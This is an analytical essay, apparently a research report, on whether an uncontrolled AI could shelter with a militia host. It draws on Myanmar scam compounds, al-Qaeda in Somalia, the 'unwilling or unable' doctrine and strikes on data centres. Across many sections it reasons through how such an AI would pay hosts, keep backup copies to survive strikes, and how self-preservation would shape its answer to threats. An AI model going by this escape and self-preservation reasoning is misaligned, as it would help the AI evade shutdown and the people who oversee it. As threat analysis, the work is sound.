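On 5 February 2025 Thailand made a broader cut, stopping 20.37 megawatts of supply to five border areas, enough to run about 1,450 H100 servers and their cooling. It also suspended fuel exports and cut cross-border internet links. About 40% of Shwe Kokko's usual lights were off that night (The Phuket News, *Myanmar towns powered down but not out*, 2025). But a resident of Payathonzu, another affected town, told Reuters that big generators had been arriving for two days and that the scam centres were still working while many locals had no power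 (Daily Maverick, 2025).

The militia responded the next day by handing 61 workers to Thailand, and the crackdown that began that month eventually sent about 7,000 home, according to eNCA's *SpaceX says 'disabled' 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centres*. The syndicates could recruit or traffic replacements, so giving up workers hurt the militia much less than expelling its tenants would have.

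By the end of the year the compounds depended less on Thailand. The Star's *Myanmar declares a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams* (2025) reported that C4ADS, an American research group, had examined satellite images of 21 compounds and found construction or expansion at 14 since January. Some had solar panels. Justice For Myanmar had found none on any compound's roof in March.

They had also turned to satellite internet. Eight major compounds had 2,492 Starlink connections in April 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?*. In October the army raided KK Park, detained 2,198 people and seized 30 sets of Starlink equipment, according to state media reports cited in Castanet's *Myanmar military raids major cybercrime center, detains over 2,000 people*. Days later SpaceX announced that it had shut off more than 2,500 terminals,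 but Stimson Center cites reports that it missed some at KK Park and another compound. No public figures show how much business the compounds lost from the shut-off, so the case does not prove that cutting off a militia's tenants will stop them.

### The move to new sites

Explosions and demolition seriously damaged KK Park. Eric Heintz, an analyst at the International Justice Mission, told PBS Frontline that nobody could restart operations there at the same scale, but that they might move elsewhere.

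Over the following year, the army inspected more than 300 buildings in Shwe Kokko, found scams in 77 of them, and began demolitions with the militia's agreement, according to Karen News' *Junta demolishes more telecom scam buildings in Shwe Kokko* (2026). State media said that by 8 November 2026 demolition teams had destroyed 90% of the six-storey buildings used for scams and gambling there and 30% of the five-storey ones, but gave no totals.

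While the army was demolishing the buildings, the militia was moving the people who used them to a new complex. In September 2026 it was taking Chinese operators out of Shwe Kokko daily under armed escort, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border*. The complex stood on land the militia had bought in 2023, so it may have prepared a refuge well before the crackdown.

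Other operators went to Payathonzu, a border town under a second militia, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA). DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko* (2026) reports that soldiers and men from both militias collected at least 100,000 baht (about $3,000) per Chinese national at three checkpoints on the way. Both militias deny protecting scams. Olson would have called the checkpoints roving banditry, because men guarding a road take what they can from people they may never see again, while the militia at either end of the road prefers to collect rent.

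Smaller sites also appeared in Yangon, where police arrested more than 220 suspects in three raids in November 2026. One group had allegedly been working since May. Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Raids Scam Compounds in Myawaddy* (2026) reports that soldiers entered three compounds in Myawaddy on 27 November and detained over 150 workers. The same month, the United States froze the assets of the DKBA's commander. After almost two years of power cuts, disabled terminals, raids and sanctions, the industry was more scattered, but it and its chief landlord were still operating.

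### Hosts who lost their protection

Other hosts in Myanmar did much worse. The Kokang militia, also an ally of the army, sheltered scam syndicates in Laukkai, a city on the Chinese border. In October 2023 its men reportedly killed more than 60 Chinese citizens who were trying to escape from one of the syndicates. Within days, rebel groups with close ties to China launched an offensive, and they took the city in early January 2024. The rebels dismantled the scam compounds, and more than 40,000 Chinese citizens went home. Later that month Myanmar's army put the militia's fugitive leaders on a charter flight to China, according to Ruser. The militia had spent years earning the army's protection, but the army stopped protecting it once angering China would have done more harm than losing the militia's loyalty.

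China also pressed the United Wa State Army, its closest ally among Myanmar's armed groups. The group then cracked down on scams in its own territory and purged senior members involved in them. Saw Chit Thu's tenants had meanwhile shifted away from targeting Chinese victims, according to USIP's *Myanmar Scam Hubs Revive Fast After China Eases Pressure on Junta*. His territory is also much farther from China, so the choice of victims may not be the only reason he survived.

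A rival can expose a compound without planning a raid. In November 2025, KNU forces fighting near the village of Min Let Pan entered a DKBA stronghold after a surrender and found a scam centre with around 2,000 workers, according to Karen News' *KNU calls for international Cooperation after uncovering covert telecom scam hub* (2025). They detained the workers and asked other countries to help investigate.

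### An AI as a tenant

The Myanmar case shows that a militia can keep a bargain with foreign criminals for years without a court to enforce it and despite heavy outside pressure. A militia could depend on an AI less than on those criminals, and the AI's own position would probably be less secure than theirs, for reasons that have little to do with electricity or satellite links.

Saw Chit Thu has many tenants. If he robbed one syndicate, the others would hear of it and might take their rent to the DKBA, which gives each tenant some protection. A commander who hosts a single AI has no other tenants to lose, so betraying it would cost him only its payments, unless he hopes to attract more AIs.

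The syndicates could also move easily. Ruser points out that a scam centre needs little more than computers, electricity, an internet connection, a rented building and police who ignore it. Its staff can travel by car and start again in another town. An AI's machines would be harder to move, and the AI would have to trust the commander's men to set them up at the new site.

On the other hand, an AI needs no dormitories, watchtowers or trafficked workers. Analysts found the compounds partly by their size and lights, and escaped workers described who guarded them. A single server in a back room would be much harder to spot, and fewer people would know enough to betray it.

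Saw Chit Thu can guess how his tenants, the syndicate bosses, will act under pressure, because they want money and fear a Chinese prison. He could not make the same guess about an AI, and that doubt would make him more willing to hand it over if a foreign government offered him $30 million.

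## What al-Qaeda's failure in Somalia shows about failed states as refuges

The scam syndicates in Myanmar rent from militias that already control their territory. In 1993 al-Qaeda attempted something harder when it tried to set up a base in Somalia, which had no government. American forces later captured letters and reports in which al-Qaeda members described the attempt to their leaders. These papers are an unusually frank record of the problems a foreign group faced in a failed state.

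Al-Qaeda's failure in Somalia contradicts a view that became popular after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Weak Links*, the attacks quickly persuaded American policymakers that fragile states bred threats to other countries. President George W. Bush wrote in his 2002 security strategy that failing states now threatened America more than conquering ones did.

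### The mission of 1993

*Al-Qa’ida’s (Mis)Adventures in the Horn of Africa* (2007), by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, is the main study of the captured papers. It analyses 27 documents, most of them from 1992 to 1994, and draws on the center's own interviews and fieldwork. It compares Somalia with Kenya, which had a working but corrupt government.

Osama bin Laden moved to Khartoum, Sudan, in 1992. In January 1993 one of his senior commanders, Mohammed Atef, known as Abu Hafs, chose a team to find a replacement for al-Qaeda's bases in Afghanistan. The next month, twelve senior members began leaving for Somalia through Nairobi. With the agreement of a Somali Islamist group, al-Ittihad al-Islami, they set up training camps at Lu'uq, near the Ethiopian border, and Bosaso, on the north coast. They later added a third in the Ogaden, the Somali-speaking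 east of Ethiopia. They expected security to cost little, because there was no police force to hide from, and they expected poor Somalis to welcome the pay. After about eighteen months they had achieved none of their main aims.

The Combating Terrorism Center blames four problems for al-Qaeda's failure, beginning with the cost of security and transport. With no government keeping order, every journey needed protection. Saif al-Islam, who led the team in Somalia, recorded that eight Arabs travelled through the Ogaden to Lu'uq with 80 local guards. Transport from Nairobi to Lu'uq cost $150 a person, and the roads were bad. On another journey, a caravan was ambushed soon after a member of al-Qaeda urged its leader to take a safer road. The leader had answered that the tribes along the road they were on were Somalis and sympathetic.

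Local allies were also unreliable. One took $20,000 for a council that, Saif al-Islam complained, did not even have maps of enemy positions. Clan leaders wanted the American and United Nations troops to leave, but they cared more about defending themselves against rival clans. When a businessman brought money for the local sheikhs and told them the Islamists were bad for the area, Saif al-Islam decided that businessmen were now the main enemy.

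The best places for training were remote and thinly populated, so food and other supplies were hard to get. Saif al-Islam estimated that one camp would cost at least $130,000 for three months, before administration, propaganda and payments to the tribe. His arithmetic is doubtful, since he allowed $45 a month for each person's basic needs but gave the total for thirty people as $13,500, ten times too much. Even so, he was clearly asking for far more than his superiors in Afghanistan expected, since one of them had described the military effort as simple and inexpensive.

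Finally, al-Qaeda had trouble moving money. Banks barely functioned in the region, and the group seems to have made poor use of hawala dealers, who transfer money through networks of trust and handle much of Somali finance. One member was desperate for $21,600 that had not arrived, and another had run up debts of $4,000 in Djibouti.

Abu Hafs was one of the men who had gone looking for a base in a failed state, but within a couple of years he was advising his colleagues to stay in Sudan, which had a functioning government. After visiting the area, he recommended holding the training courses in Khartoum instead, because it would be safer and would save the cost of transport. Sudan's government had invited al-Qaeda in, and bin Laden's businesses there employed more than 500 people.

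### Why Kenya suited al-Qaeda better

Al-Qaeda's members had much less trouble in Kenya than in Somalia. They chartered small planes from a Nairobi airport, married local women and opened businesses. One of them, Mohamed Odeh, settled in a coastal district and won a contract to supply seafood to a five-star hotel in Nairobi. He flew out on false papers the night before a truck bomb destroyed the American embassy in Nairobi in August 1998, killing about 220 people. A New York court later convicted him for his part in the attack.

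From this comparison, the Combating Terrorism Center concludes that weak states suit groups like al-Qaeda better than failed ones. Kenya had roads, banks, airports and many Western targets. Its police rarely caught anyone, and because it was a sovereign country, foreign troops could not simply step in. The researchers apply the same reasoning to Afghanistan, where they think al-Qaeda benefited from the Taliban state's protection rather than from the absence of a state.

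Matt Bryden, a specialist on Somalia, had reached a similar view a few years earlier when he considered why bin Laden did not move his headquarters to Somalia in 1999. Nobody there could protect him as the Taliban did. Large groups of foreigners would have stood out, and foreign forces could easily reach most of the country from neighbouring countries. News also travelled fast and loyalties shifted, so al-Qaeda's members would have been in constant danger of exposure. In March 2003 American and Kenyan officers, helped by a Somali militia, abducted one suspected member from a hospital in Mogadishu.

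Kenya's government also had a reason not to eliminate terrorism within its borders. Foreign governments were giving it military and police aid because terrorists were active there, and the aid might shrink if the terrorists disappeared. The researchers therefore argue that donors should reward a government's effort against terrorism, not the size of its terrorist problem. If rich countries ever paid poor ones to hunt for uncontrolled AIs, they would also have to reward effort rather than the size of the problem.

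Protection in a weak state can be for sale, as it is in a failed one. Felicien Kabuga, a businessman wanted for his part in the Rwandan genocide, reportedly lived in Kenya for years with the knowledge of senior politicians, despite an American reward of $5 million. Foreign agents seized Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of a Kurdish rebel group, while he was on his way to Nairobi's airport. The Combating Terrorism Center cites reports that Turkey had paid two senior members of the Kenyan government $40 million to allow it. Even a government that openly sponsors militants can turn against them. Sudan forced bin Laden out in 1996, after its support for militants had begun to damage its diplomatic relations.

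Carter's *A blessing or a curse?* uses data on many terrorist groups and finds that money and other resources from a state sponsor help a group survive, but a sponsor that also provides a safe haven makes it more likely that the group's enemy will destroy it by force. This is not what one would expect from the West Point study. A state's protection may therefore be worth less than it appeared in the 1990s, when al-Qaeda was living in Afghanistan.

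An AI would need the electricity grid, internet connections and repair shops even more than al-Qaeda did, and Kenya has all of them. It would not need targets such as embassies and tourist hotels nearby, because the companies it defrauds can be anywhere. But its server could not flee over the border into Somalia when the police came close, the way several al-Qaeda members did.

### Doubts about the documents

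The Combating Terrorism Center acknowledges that its evidence is limited. Some of the papers are damaged or illegible, and the collection is only a small part of what al-Qaeda's members must have written to each other. The writers may have exaggerated their successes. Many were new to Somalia and made basic mistakes about its geography, clans and politics.

The timing may also have made Somalia look like a worse refuge than it usually was. More than 30,000 foreign troops began landing in December 1992, just before al-Qaeda's team set out. The team quickly became preoccupied with attacking them and had to operate under heavy surveillance. A quieter group that arrived after the last troops left in 1995 might have faced fewer difficulties.

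The study's claim that no major international attack had received support from Somalia since 2001 fits poorly with its own evidence. It reports that a suspect in the November 2002 attacks near Mombasa, which killed 15 people at a hotel, said he had trained with al-Qaeda in Mogadishu until late 2001. Bryden also reports that the attacks left a trail back to Somalia, and describes the country as a poor headquarters but a useful logistics hub and "bolt hole". On that evidence, Somalia did help al-Qaeda, but as a support base for its operations in Kenya.

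### What the statistics add

A comparison of two countries can't show what failed states do in general, but two larger studies linked state failure to terrorism. *Incubators of Terror* (Piazza, 2008) analysed 197 countries from 1973 to 2003. Countries with chronic state failure were more likely to host groups that attacked abroad, to have citizens who carried out such attacks, and to be attacked from abroad themselves. *Do Democracy and Free Markets Protect Us from Terrorism?* (Piazza, 2008) covered 153 countries and found that state failure predicted terrorism, while democracy and economic openness did not.

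Hehir (2020) argues that there is no causal relationship between failed states and international terrorism, and that claims about democracy preventing terrorism are exaggerated at best. Patrick (2017), in *Civil Wars & Transnational Threats*, is more worried about fairly functional countries whose institutions have been hollowed out by corruption. He does not think that war-torn states are the main source of transnational terrorism, organised crime or epidemics. His view is close to the West Point conclusion and covers more than one region.

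Piazza and the sceptics disagree less than they seem to, partly because "failure" covers many different conditions. Researchers often count any large civil war as state failure, so a country like Colombia can appear in their data even though its government never collapsed. Later figures, for 1999 to 2008, suggest that most failed and failing states were not especially prone to terrorism, but that those at war or in political collapse were. Cause and effect can also run in both directions, because a violent group may cause a state to fail.

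More importantly for an AI, Piazza's figures include homegrown groups. Civil wars produce many of these groups, whose members have relatives, land and grievances in the country. Al-Qaeda's team in 1993 had none of these in Somalia. Failed states can produce a lot of terrorism and still be bad places for foreigners to hide. An AI would be in the foreigners' position, so the two-country study is a better guide to its prospects than Piazza's statistics on 197 countries.

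RAND (2007) assesses these questions separately for eight regions around the world. It first judges how ungoverned each region is, and then uses four other measures to judge how useful the region would be to terrorists. It defines ungoverned territory broadly, as any area where central government is weak or absent, which includes the Kenyan coast as well as Somalia.

TRANSCEND's *The Losing War against Ungoverned Spaces* uses four measures of how ungoverned a place is: how far the state reaches into society, whether it has a monopoly on force, whether it controls its borders, and whether other states intervene there. It argues that the problem is growing by these measures. But they cover only the first half of RAND's framework and leave out the second, which is what a group could use there, such as infrastructure, sources of income, a sympathetic population and the chance to go unnoticed.

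The militia commander's compound would score very high for lack of government but much worse on infrastructure. A sympathetic population was very important to al-Qaeda, but an AI hardly needs one, so anyone applying RAND's approach to AI hosting would need to choose new measures for the second stage.

### Jihadist territories since 2007

The West Point study ends in the spring of 2007, a few months after Ethiopian troops drove an alliance of Islamic courts out of Mogadishu. The study said that Somalia's Islamists might disperse quietly, as they had after earlier defeats, but warned that a more radical movement could quickly return. Al-Shabaab, which had been the courts' youth militia, became that movement. It controlled most of southern Somalia by 2010 and formally joined al-Qaeda in 2012. It has since lost the main cities but still holds much of the countryside.

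Al-Shabaab's success does not refute the lesson of al-Qaeda's failure, because al-Shabaab succeeded by governing rather than by exploiting disorder. It runs courts that even people from government areas use, because they decide quickly and enforce their rulings. Its checkpoints give lorry drivers receipts so that the next checkpoint won't charge them again. Its members and leaders are mostly Somalis, so they did not have to buy their way into the clans as al-Qaeda's team had to.

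Foreigners in the movement were much less secure. Fazul Abdullah Mohammed, whom the United States wanted for the embassy bombings, took a wrong turning in Mogadishu in June 2011, and government soldiers shot him at a checkpoint. Some suspected that rivals in al-Shabaab had sent him that way. Two years later, al-Shabaab killed Omar Hammami, an American who had been one of its best-known propagandists, after he quarrelled with its leader.

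Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen captured Mukalla, a port city of several hundred thousand people, in April 2015. It taxed the port, repaired public services and left much of the daily administration to a council of local notables. It held the city for a year, until Yemeni troops backed by the United Arab Emirates retook it. The branch's leader at the time had already advised a sister group in North Africa to win people over by providing food, electricity and water.

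Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen planned its best-known attacks on the West before it had held a city. It was behind the attempt to blow up an airliner over Detroit in December 2009 and the bombs hidden in printer cartridges on cargo planes in October 2010. Yemen had a recognised government then, but it had little control over the provinces where the group lived among the tribes. This strongly supports the view that weak states make good bases for attacks abroad.

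Islamic State is the strongest evidence against the West Point conclusion, because it used collapsed parts of Syria and Iraq as a base for a major attack abroad. From 2014 it ruled several million people there, and in November 2015 it organised attacks in Paris that killed 130 people. It established this base by building something like a state, with courts and oil sales. This also gave its enemies many targets to bomb, and it lost its last village in Syria in March 2019.

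The Islamic State's branch in Puntland, in north-eastern Somalia, held one small port for a few weeks in 2016 and was otherwise based in the mountains. It raised money by extorting businesses in Bosaso, and the US Treasury estimated that it collected nearly $2 million in the first half of 2022. There were businesses to extort because Bosaso is a busy port where Puntland's administration keeps a fair degree of order. Puntland's forces, with foreign air support, captured most of the group's mountain bases in 2025.

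Disorder gave each of these groups its opening, but al-Shabaab, the Yemeni branch and Islamic State held towns by restoring order. The Puntland branch drew its income from places where others kept order. Al-Qaeda's own team had noticed the value of order in 1993 at the coastal village of Ras Kamboni, where its presence kept robbers away. Fishermen began spending the night on shore again, brought the team fish and asked it to stay and govern. The Combating Terrorism Center regards Ras Kamboni as perhaps the only place in Somalia where al-Qaeda established itself for long.

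An AI would therefore do best with a host who had already brought order to his territory. But a host strong enough to govern will also want to control what people do there. In January 2014 al-Shabaab ordered telephone companies to shut off mobile internet in the areas it controlled, because it feared that people would use it to spy. A group with that fear would also object to an AI with a satellite link.

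### How the terrorist comparison breaks down

The West Point researchers think terrorists want a refuge largely because their organisations are hard to manage. Leaders have to rely on people who may steal, disobey orders or kill the wrong victims. Jamal al-Fadl, for example, stole money from al-Qaeda, fled when it found out and became a witness for the American government. Leaders can supervise their members more closely, but that takes more messages and meetings, which make it easier for the police to find the group. In a refuge, leaders can supervise as closely as they like.

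An AI may have little need of a refuge to keep its agents working together. They can all be copies of one model, they need no wages, and they can pass messages inside a single server. Nobody has shown that such copies would stay loyal to a common plan for months, but if they didn't, a militia's compound would be no better than a rented server for dealing with them. The AI would therefore judge a compound almost entirely by how well it kept the machines running and out of reach.

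### The four problems for an AI

Al-Qaeda paid for security and transport whenever its people moved. The only person an AI would need to move is an occasional technician. Its server would have to be delivered once, and after that a single small lorry could bring a month's diesel, which is much easier than moving teams of men. But the AI would be more vulnerable to a single failure. If bandits stole the lorry, the server would stop when its fuel ran out, whereas men in a camp could eat less or walk to the next town.

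An AI would also have less need to choose between remoteness and supplies. Al-Qaeda needed space to fire weapons without attracting attention, so it went to places where food was scarce. A server needs only one room, which can be in a town with fuel sellers and telephone engineers. If the commander moved it to the hills to hide it, supplying it would become as much of a problem as it was for al-Qaeda. At Libya's black-market price, a day's diesel for one server would cost about as much as Saif al-Islam budgeted for the basic needs of fifty men, after adjusting for inflation.

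An AI could move money much more easily than al-Qaeda could. It could earn money online and hold it in cryptocurrency, so no courier would have to carry cash through Nairobi. Most adults in Somalia also now pay for ordinary purchases by mobile phone, which was not possible in 1993. But an AI cannot show identity papers in a shop or take delivery of banknotes, so someone in Somalia would have to open the account or exchange the cryptocurrency for something a fuel seller will accept. That person could keep some or all of the money.

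Unreliable allies would hurt an AI much more than they hurt al-Qaeda. In January 1994, Saif al-Adel, another al-Qaeda commander, suggested buying a boat and training one of the group's own members to sail it, because he did not trust the local captains. When its allies failed, al-Qaeda could do such jobs itself, threaten people who cheated it, or leave. Young Somalis also sometimes joined it out of conviction. An AI in the compound has no members of its own to sail a boat or carry a gun, and it cannot leave by itself, so every physical task depends on someone who might betray it.

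An AI might understand its hosts better than al-Qaeda did. Somali clans baffled al-Qaeda's members, who called the people they met stingy and greedy. An AI could speak the language, remember every promise and never lose its temper, although its information about a particular clan might be sparse or out of date. This would help only up to a point. The people of Ras Kamboni wanted al-Qaeda's men to stay because the men guarded the well and kept robbers out. An AI would have to ask the commander to do that, and the villagers would be grateful to him rather than to the AI.

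## Attack from outside and the missing shield of sovereignty

The commander's forty men could guard the server against robbers and perhaps a rival militia, but could do little to stop a missile. A server in Frankfurt is safe from missiles mainly because it stands on German soil. The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other's territory, and a country that bombed Frankfurt would risk war with Germany and its NATO allies, along with the loss of trade and diplomatic support. It would also have no reason to bomb the server, because it could ask the German authorities to switch it off.

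Sovereignty protects an AI only if the government is on its side. In Ånestrand's scenario, some recognised governments welcome rogue AIs, and using force against an AI they host would mean attacking a country with an army, trading partners and a seat at the United Nations. Al-Qaeda had this kind of protection in Sudan and Afghanistan. The commander can't offer it because he has no air force to retaliate with, little trade for other countries to lose and no ambassador to protest.

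But the commander's town is still part of a recognised state, whose government has the legal right to object to a foreign strike there or to permit one. That government may want the commander dead, so it may not use this right to protect the AI.

### The costs that remain

A strike on the compound could still kill civilians, because a server needs only a room and the compound could be in a crowded town. In November 2025 American airstrikes killed 12 civilians, eight of them children, at Jamaame in southern Somalia, according to an investigation by The Guardian cited in DeCamp's *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (2026). US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which carries out the strikes, confirmed that it had bombed the area on 14 and 15 November but said it lacked enough evidence to link the deaths to its bombs. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency also recorded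 12 civilian deaths around Jamaame between 16 and 18 November, but its figures include ground fighting as well as airstrikes and do not show who caused each death (UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*).

AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025. Because few reporters work in failed states or ungoverned territory, a government may face much less political backlash for civilian deaths there than it would in Europe.

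A foreign patron could make a strike more dangerous for the attacker. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani and an Iraqi militia leader near Baghdad's airport. Five days later Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, and more than 100 of the troops suffered brain injuries. Iran was avenging its own general and would probably have done much less for the militia leader alone. A patron could therefore protect the compound best by stationing some of its own officers there.

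The patron might also depend on the AI. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, leaves open how far an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict, because it is unclear where states would draw their red lines.

Most militias have weak air defences. Many own shoulder-fired missiles, but these reach only about four kilometres up, and large armed drones usually fly higher. A patron could supply better defences.

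The attacker also has to hit the right building. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. The United States said the factory was linked to nerve gas production, relying largely on a soil sample, but it never proved this publicly, and many experts came to doubt the claim. An AI server would be even harder to identify from the air, because the building housing it would look like any other with a generator and an air conditioner.

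Soldiers on the ground could confirm the target and bring back its drives, as American commandos did with bin Laden's computers in 2011. But a raid puts far more of the attacker's people at risk. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu after a raid to seize two of a warlord's aides, and American troops left Somalia within six months.

### The unwilling-or-unable doctrine

A government needs a legal justification for a strike, and Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023) lists three: the consent of the state where the target is, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Self-defence requires an armed attack, though many governments and lawyers also accept an imminent one.

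Some governments claim a right to self-defence against attacks by armed groups based in another country. Under this "unwilling or unable" doctrine, the victim state must show that the group has carried out an armed attack or is about to. If the country where the group operates has not agreed to foreign action, the victim must decide whether that country is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. If it is, the victim may use force there, but no more than self-defence requires, and must report this to the Security Council.

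Lawyers judge a country's ability by asking, among other things, whether it investigates attacks, whether it arrests or extradites the attackers, and whether it has the resources to stop them. A failed state would do badly on nearly all of these. One of the main objections to the doctrine is that no outside body has to confirm the attacked country's judgement.

Supporters of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine trace it to the law of neutrality, which lets a country at war act against enemy forces on neutral soil if the neutral government cannot or will not stop them. An early case involving an armed group was the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States to attack Canadian rebels and their American supporters. Britain later argued that the American authorities had failed to restrain them.

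States are divided over the doctrine. Terranova uses a 2016 survey by Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks, which found that ten states had explicitly endorsed it: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel. Belgium, Iran and South Africa had endorsed it implicitly. Many others, including France and India, had used force against armed groups abroad without clearly relying on the doctrine. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba objected to its use against Islamic State in Syria, citing Syria's sovereignty. The survey covers only about three dozen of the UN's 193 members.

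Even the listed supporters have not all been consistent. Russia used the argument in 2002 against Chechen rebels in Georgia, but in 2014 it called strikes in Syria unlawful unless Syria or the Security Council approved them. Governments seem to choose their position partly according to whose territory is at stake.

Belgium's version fits the commander's town best. In 2016 it told the Security Council that Islamic State had occupied a part of Syria that the Syrian government did not effectively control, and that states attacked from that part could defend themselves there. Belgium's argument ties the right to use force to the land the armed group holds and requires no judgement about the whole country.

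Terranova is mainly concerned with how AI will affect the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. She expects armed groups to acquire AI weapons, such as drone swarms, that poor countries can't stop. Those countries would nearly always count as "unable", so stronger states could bomb them whenever an armed group used such weapons from their soil. She would therefore remove the word "unable". A state that was attacked would first have to offer help, and could use force without consent only if the other government refused both to deal with the threat and to accept enough help.

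This would protect a weak but cooperative government, though less than it first appears. If the victim accepted limits on its help and then decided that those limits had made the operation ineffective, Terranova would still let it go further without approval, so the stronger country would make the final decision.

As a fallback, she suggests requiring a victim to show that it can deal with the threat better than the local government can. This test could be hard to meet when the threat is an uncontrolled AI. A foreign air force can destroy the compound more easily than a government with no troops nearby, but if the AI has copies elsewhere, destroying one server may not end the threat.

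### When a cyberattack counts as an armed attack

The AI in the compound defrauds companies and breaks into networks, but the doctrine applies only if something the AI does amounts to an armed attack. Terranova concentrates on physical attacks but cites two views on cyberattacks. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which binds no government, legal experts accept that a cyberattack can in theory qualify. The legal scholars Finlay and Payne observed in 2019 that few if any known cyberattacks seemed to reach even the lower threshold of a "use of force".

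Most states would probably treat a cyberattack as an armed attack if it killed or seriously injured several people or caused significant damage to property. Defrauding a company in Lyon is only a crime, and the breach of Hugging Face in July also falls far short of an armed attack because it injured nobody and damaged no machinery. If an AI disabled a hospital's computers and patients then died, the case would be harder because lawyers would argue over what had caused the deaths. An AI attack that derailed trains or wrecked a power station would probably qualify.

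A government might want to strike earlier because it feared what the AI would do next. It would have to argue that an armed attack was imminent, which would be difficult if the AI had only stolen money.

The law also assumes a familiar kind of attacker. Terranova writes about human groups that use AI as a weapon, and it is unclear whether a program acting by itself could count as an armed group. The commander's militia would count, but he might not have ordered the attack or even known about it. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not in itself an armed attack. By analogy, the commander could argue that he supplied only a room, fuel and guards.

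Foreign governments would have a weak case for self-defence against an AI that avoided physical harm. They might strike anyway, since nobody could easily hold them accountable, but allies might refuse to share intelligence or bases for an operation they thought unlawful.

### Consent from a powerless government

If the recognised government consented, a foreign state could strike without having to prove an armed attack, although the laws that protect civilians would still apply. The government could consent even if none of its soldiers had been near the compound for years.

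The United States operates this way in Somalia. AFRICOM's *U.S. Forces Conduct Strikes Targeting al-Shabaab* (2026) states that the command acted "in coordination with the Federal Government of Somalia". On 19 November 2026 the Somali government said in its own statement on strikes near Leego, Yora Lafagari and Jamaame that it was continuing to work with AFRICOM to eliminate al-Shabaab (Axadle's *U.S. carries out airstrikes against al-Shabaab at three locations in Somalia*).

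A government can also limit its consent. It might allow technical help but no foreign troops, and a foreign state that exceeded those limits would need another justification. The government might also ask for money or weapons in return, or refuse because the commander is an ally it needs in its own war. Consent is a weaker justification where two governments each claim to be lawful, because a patron can back whichever one refuses.

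The Security Council could authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto such a resolution. In November 2015 the Council called on states to take "all necessary measures", within international law, in the areas held by Islamic State. France, Denmark and Norway relied on that resolution. A similar resolution against an AI hosted under a permanent member's protection would be very unlikely.

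### Strikes in Somalia since 2025

American aircraft have struck Somalia about once every three days for nearly two years. AFRICOM carried out 10 strikes there in 2024 and 124 in 2025, Army Times (2026) reported. The previous yearly high was 63, in 2019, according to Stars and Stripes (2025).

The pace of strikes in 2026 has been uneven. There had been 49 by the start of April and 68 by 22 June, after a lull of about a month (Stars and Stripes, 2026). DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports a total of 106 by 3 December.

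These official figures may be too low. New America, a think tank, had counted 88 strikes by September, when AFRICOM had acknowledged 84. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) also cites a Guardian report of a covert drone campaign by the United States and the United Arab Emirates in Puntland.

The strikes show that a foreign air force can easily reach a militia's territory, but the risk depends heavily on who is in power abroad. The United States launched 48 strikes in Somalia during Joe Biden's presidency and at least 207 in Donald Trump's second term by July 2026 (FDD's Long War Journal, *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab*, 2026). The Somali government lacked effective control over much of its territory during both presidencies. The commander could therefore host an AI undisturbed for years and then lose it a few months after an election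 in another country.

The United States had also been fighting the targeted organisations for years and knew them well. AFRICOM publishes few details of each strike, but nothing suggests that any targeted a computer. Al-Shabaab has survived all the strikes, but it can recruit new fighters locally, whereas the commander would have to import a new server.

### Drones against data centres

Computing sites are easy to damage. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said drones directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

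Both countries have internationally recognised governments, modern air defences and powerful allies. None of this saved the data centres, because Iran was already at war and had accepted the consequences of attacking its neighbours. Sovereignty makes those consequences more serious, but a government willing to accept them can still attack.

The commander's compound would be easier to disable than Amazon's buildings, which have spare power supplies and repair crews. Destroying the air conditioner or generator would soon stop the server, even if the server itself wasn't hit. But the commander could replace either one far more easily than the accelerators, so the AI might be stopped for only a few days.

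Amazon advised customers in the region to back up their data and consider moving their work to data centres elsewhere. An AI could take the same precaution. Bombing the compound would not destroy a copy on a rented server in another country or on a drive in the commander's brother's house.

### Threatening the AI and its host

Generous and colleagues doubt that threats would work against a powerful rogue AI. Deterrence works only if an opponent notices a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives, and that sanctions, legal liability and even military force might have little effect once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy.

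Their argument is strongest for an AI with many copies, which would lose little if one were destroyed, and weaker for a single copy in a militia's compound. They describe the AI as self-preserving, which would give it an obvious reason to avoid being bombed. Nobody has tested how such an AI would respond, so both sides of this dispute rest on reasoning alone.

However, a threat works only if its target believes that obeying will bring safety. A government could tell the AI, "Stop attacking our hospitals or we will destroy you," but the AI would have to believe that the government would then leave it alone. Most governments would want it switched off whatever it did. If the AI expected that, it would have no reason to hold back and might act sooner.

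The commander is easier to threaten because he can give up the AI and keep his town. Suppose the AI pays him *p* dollars a month. Let *h* be the extra chance each month that hosting it brings a strike, and *L* the value he puts on what a strike would cost him, perhaps including his life. Leaving aside other temptations, he gains from hosting only while

*p* > *h* × *L*

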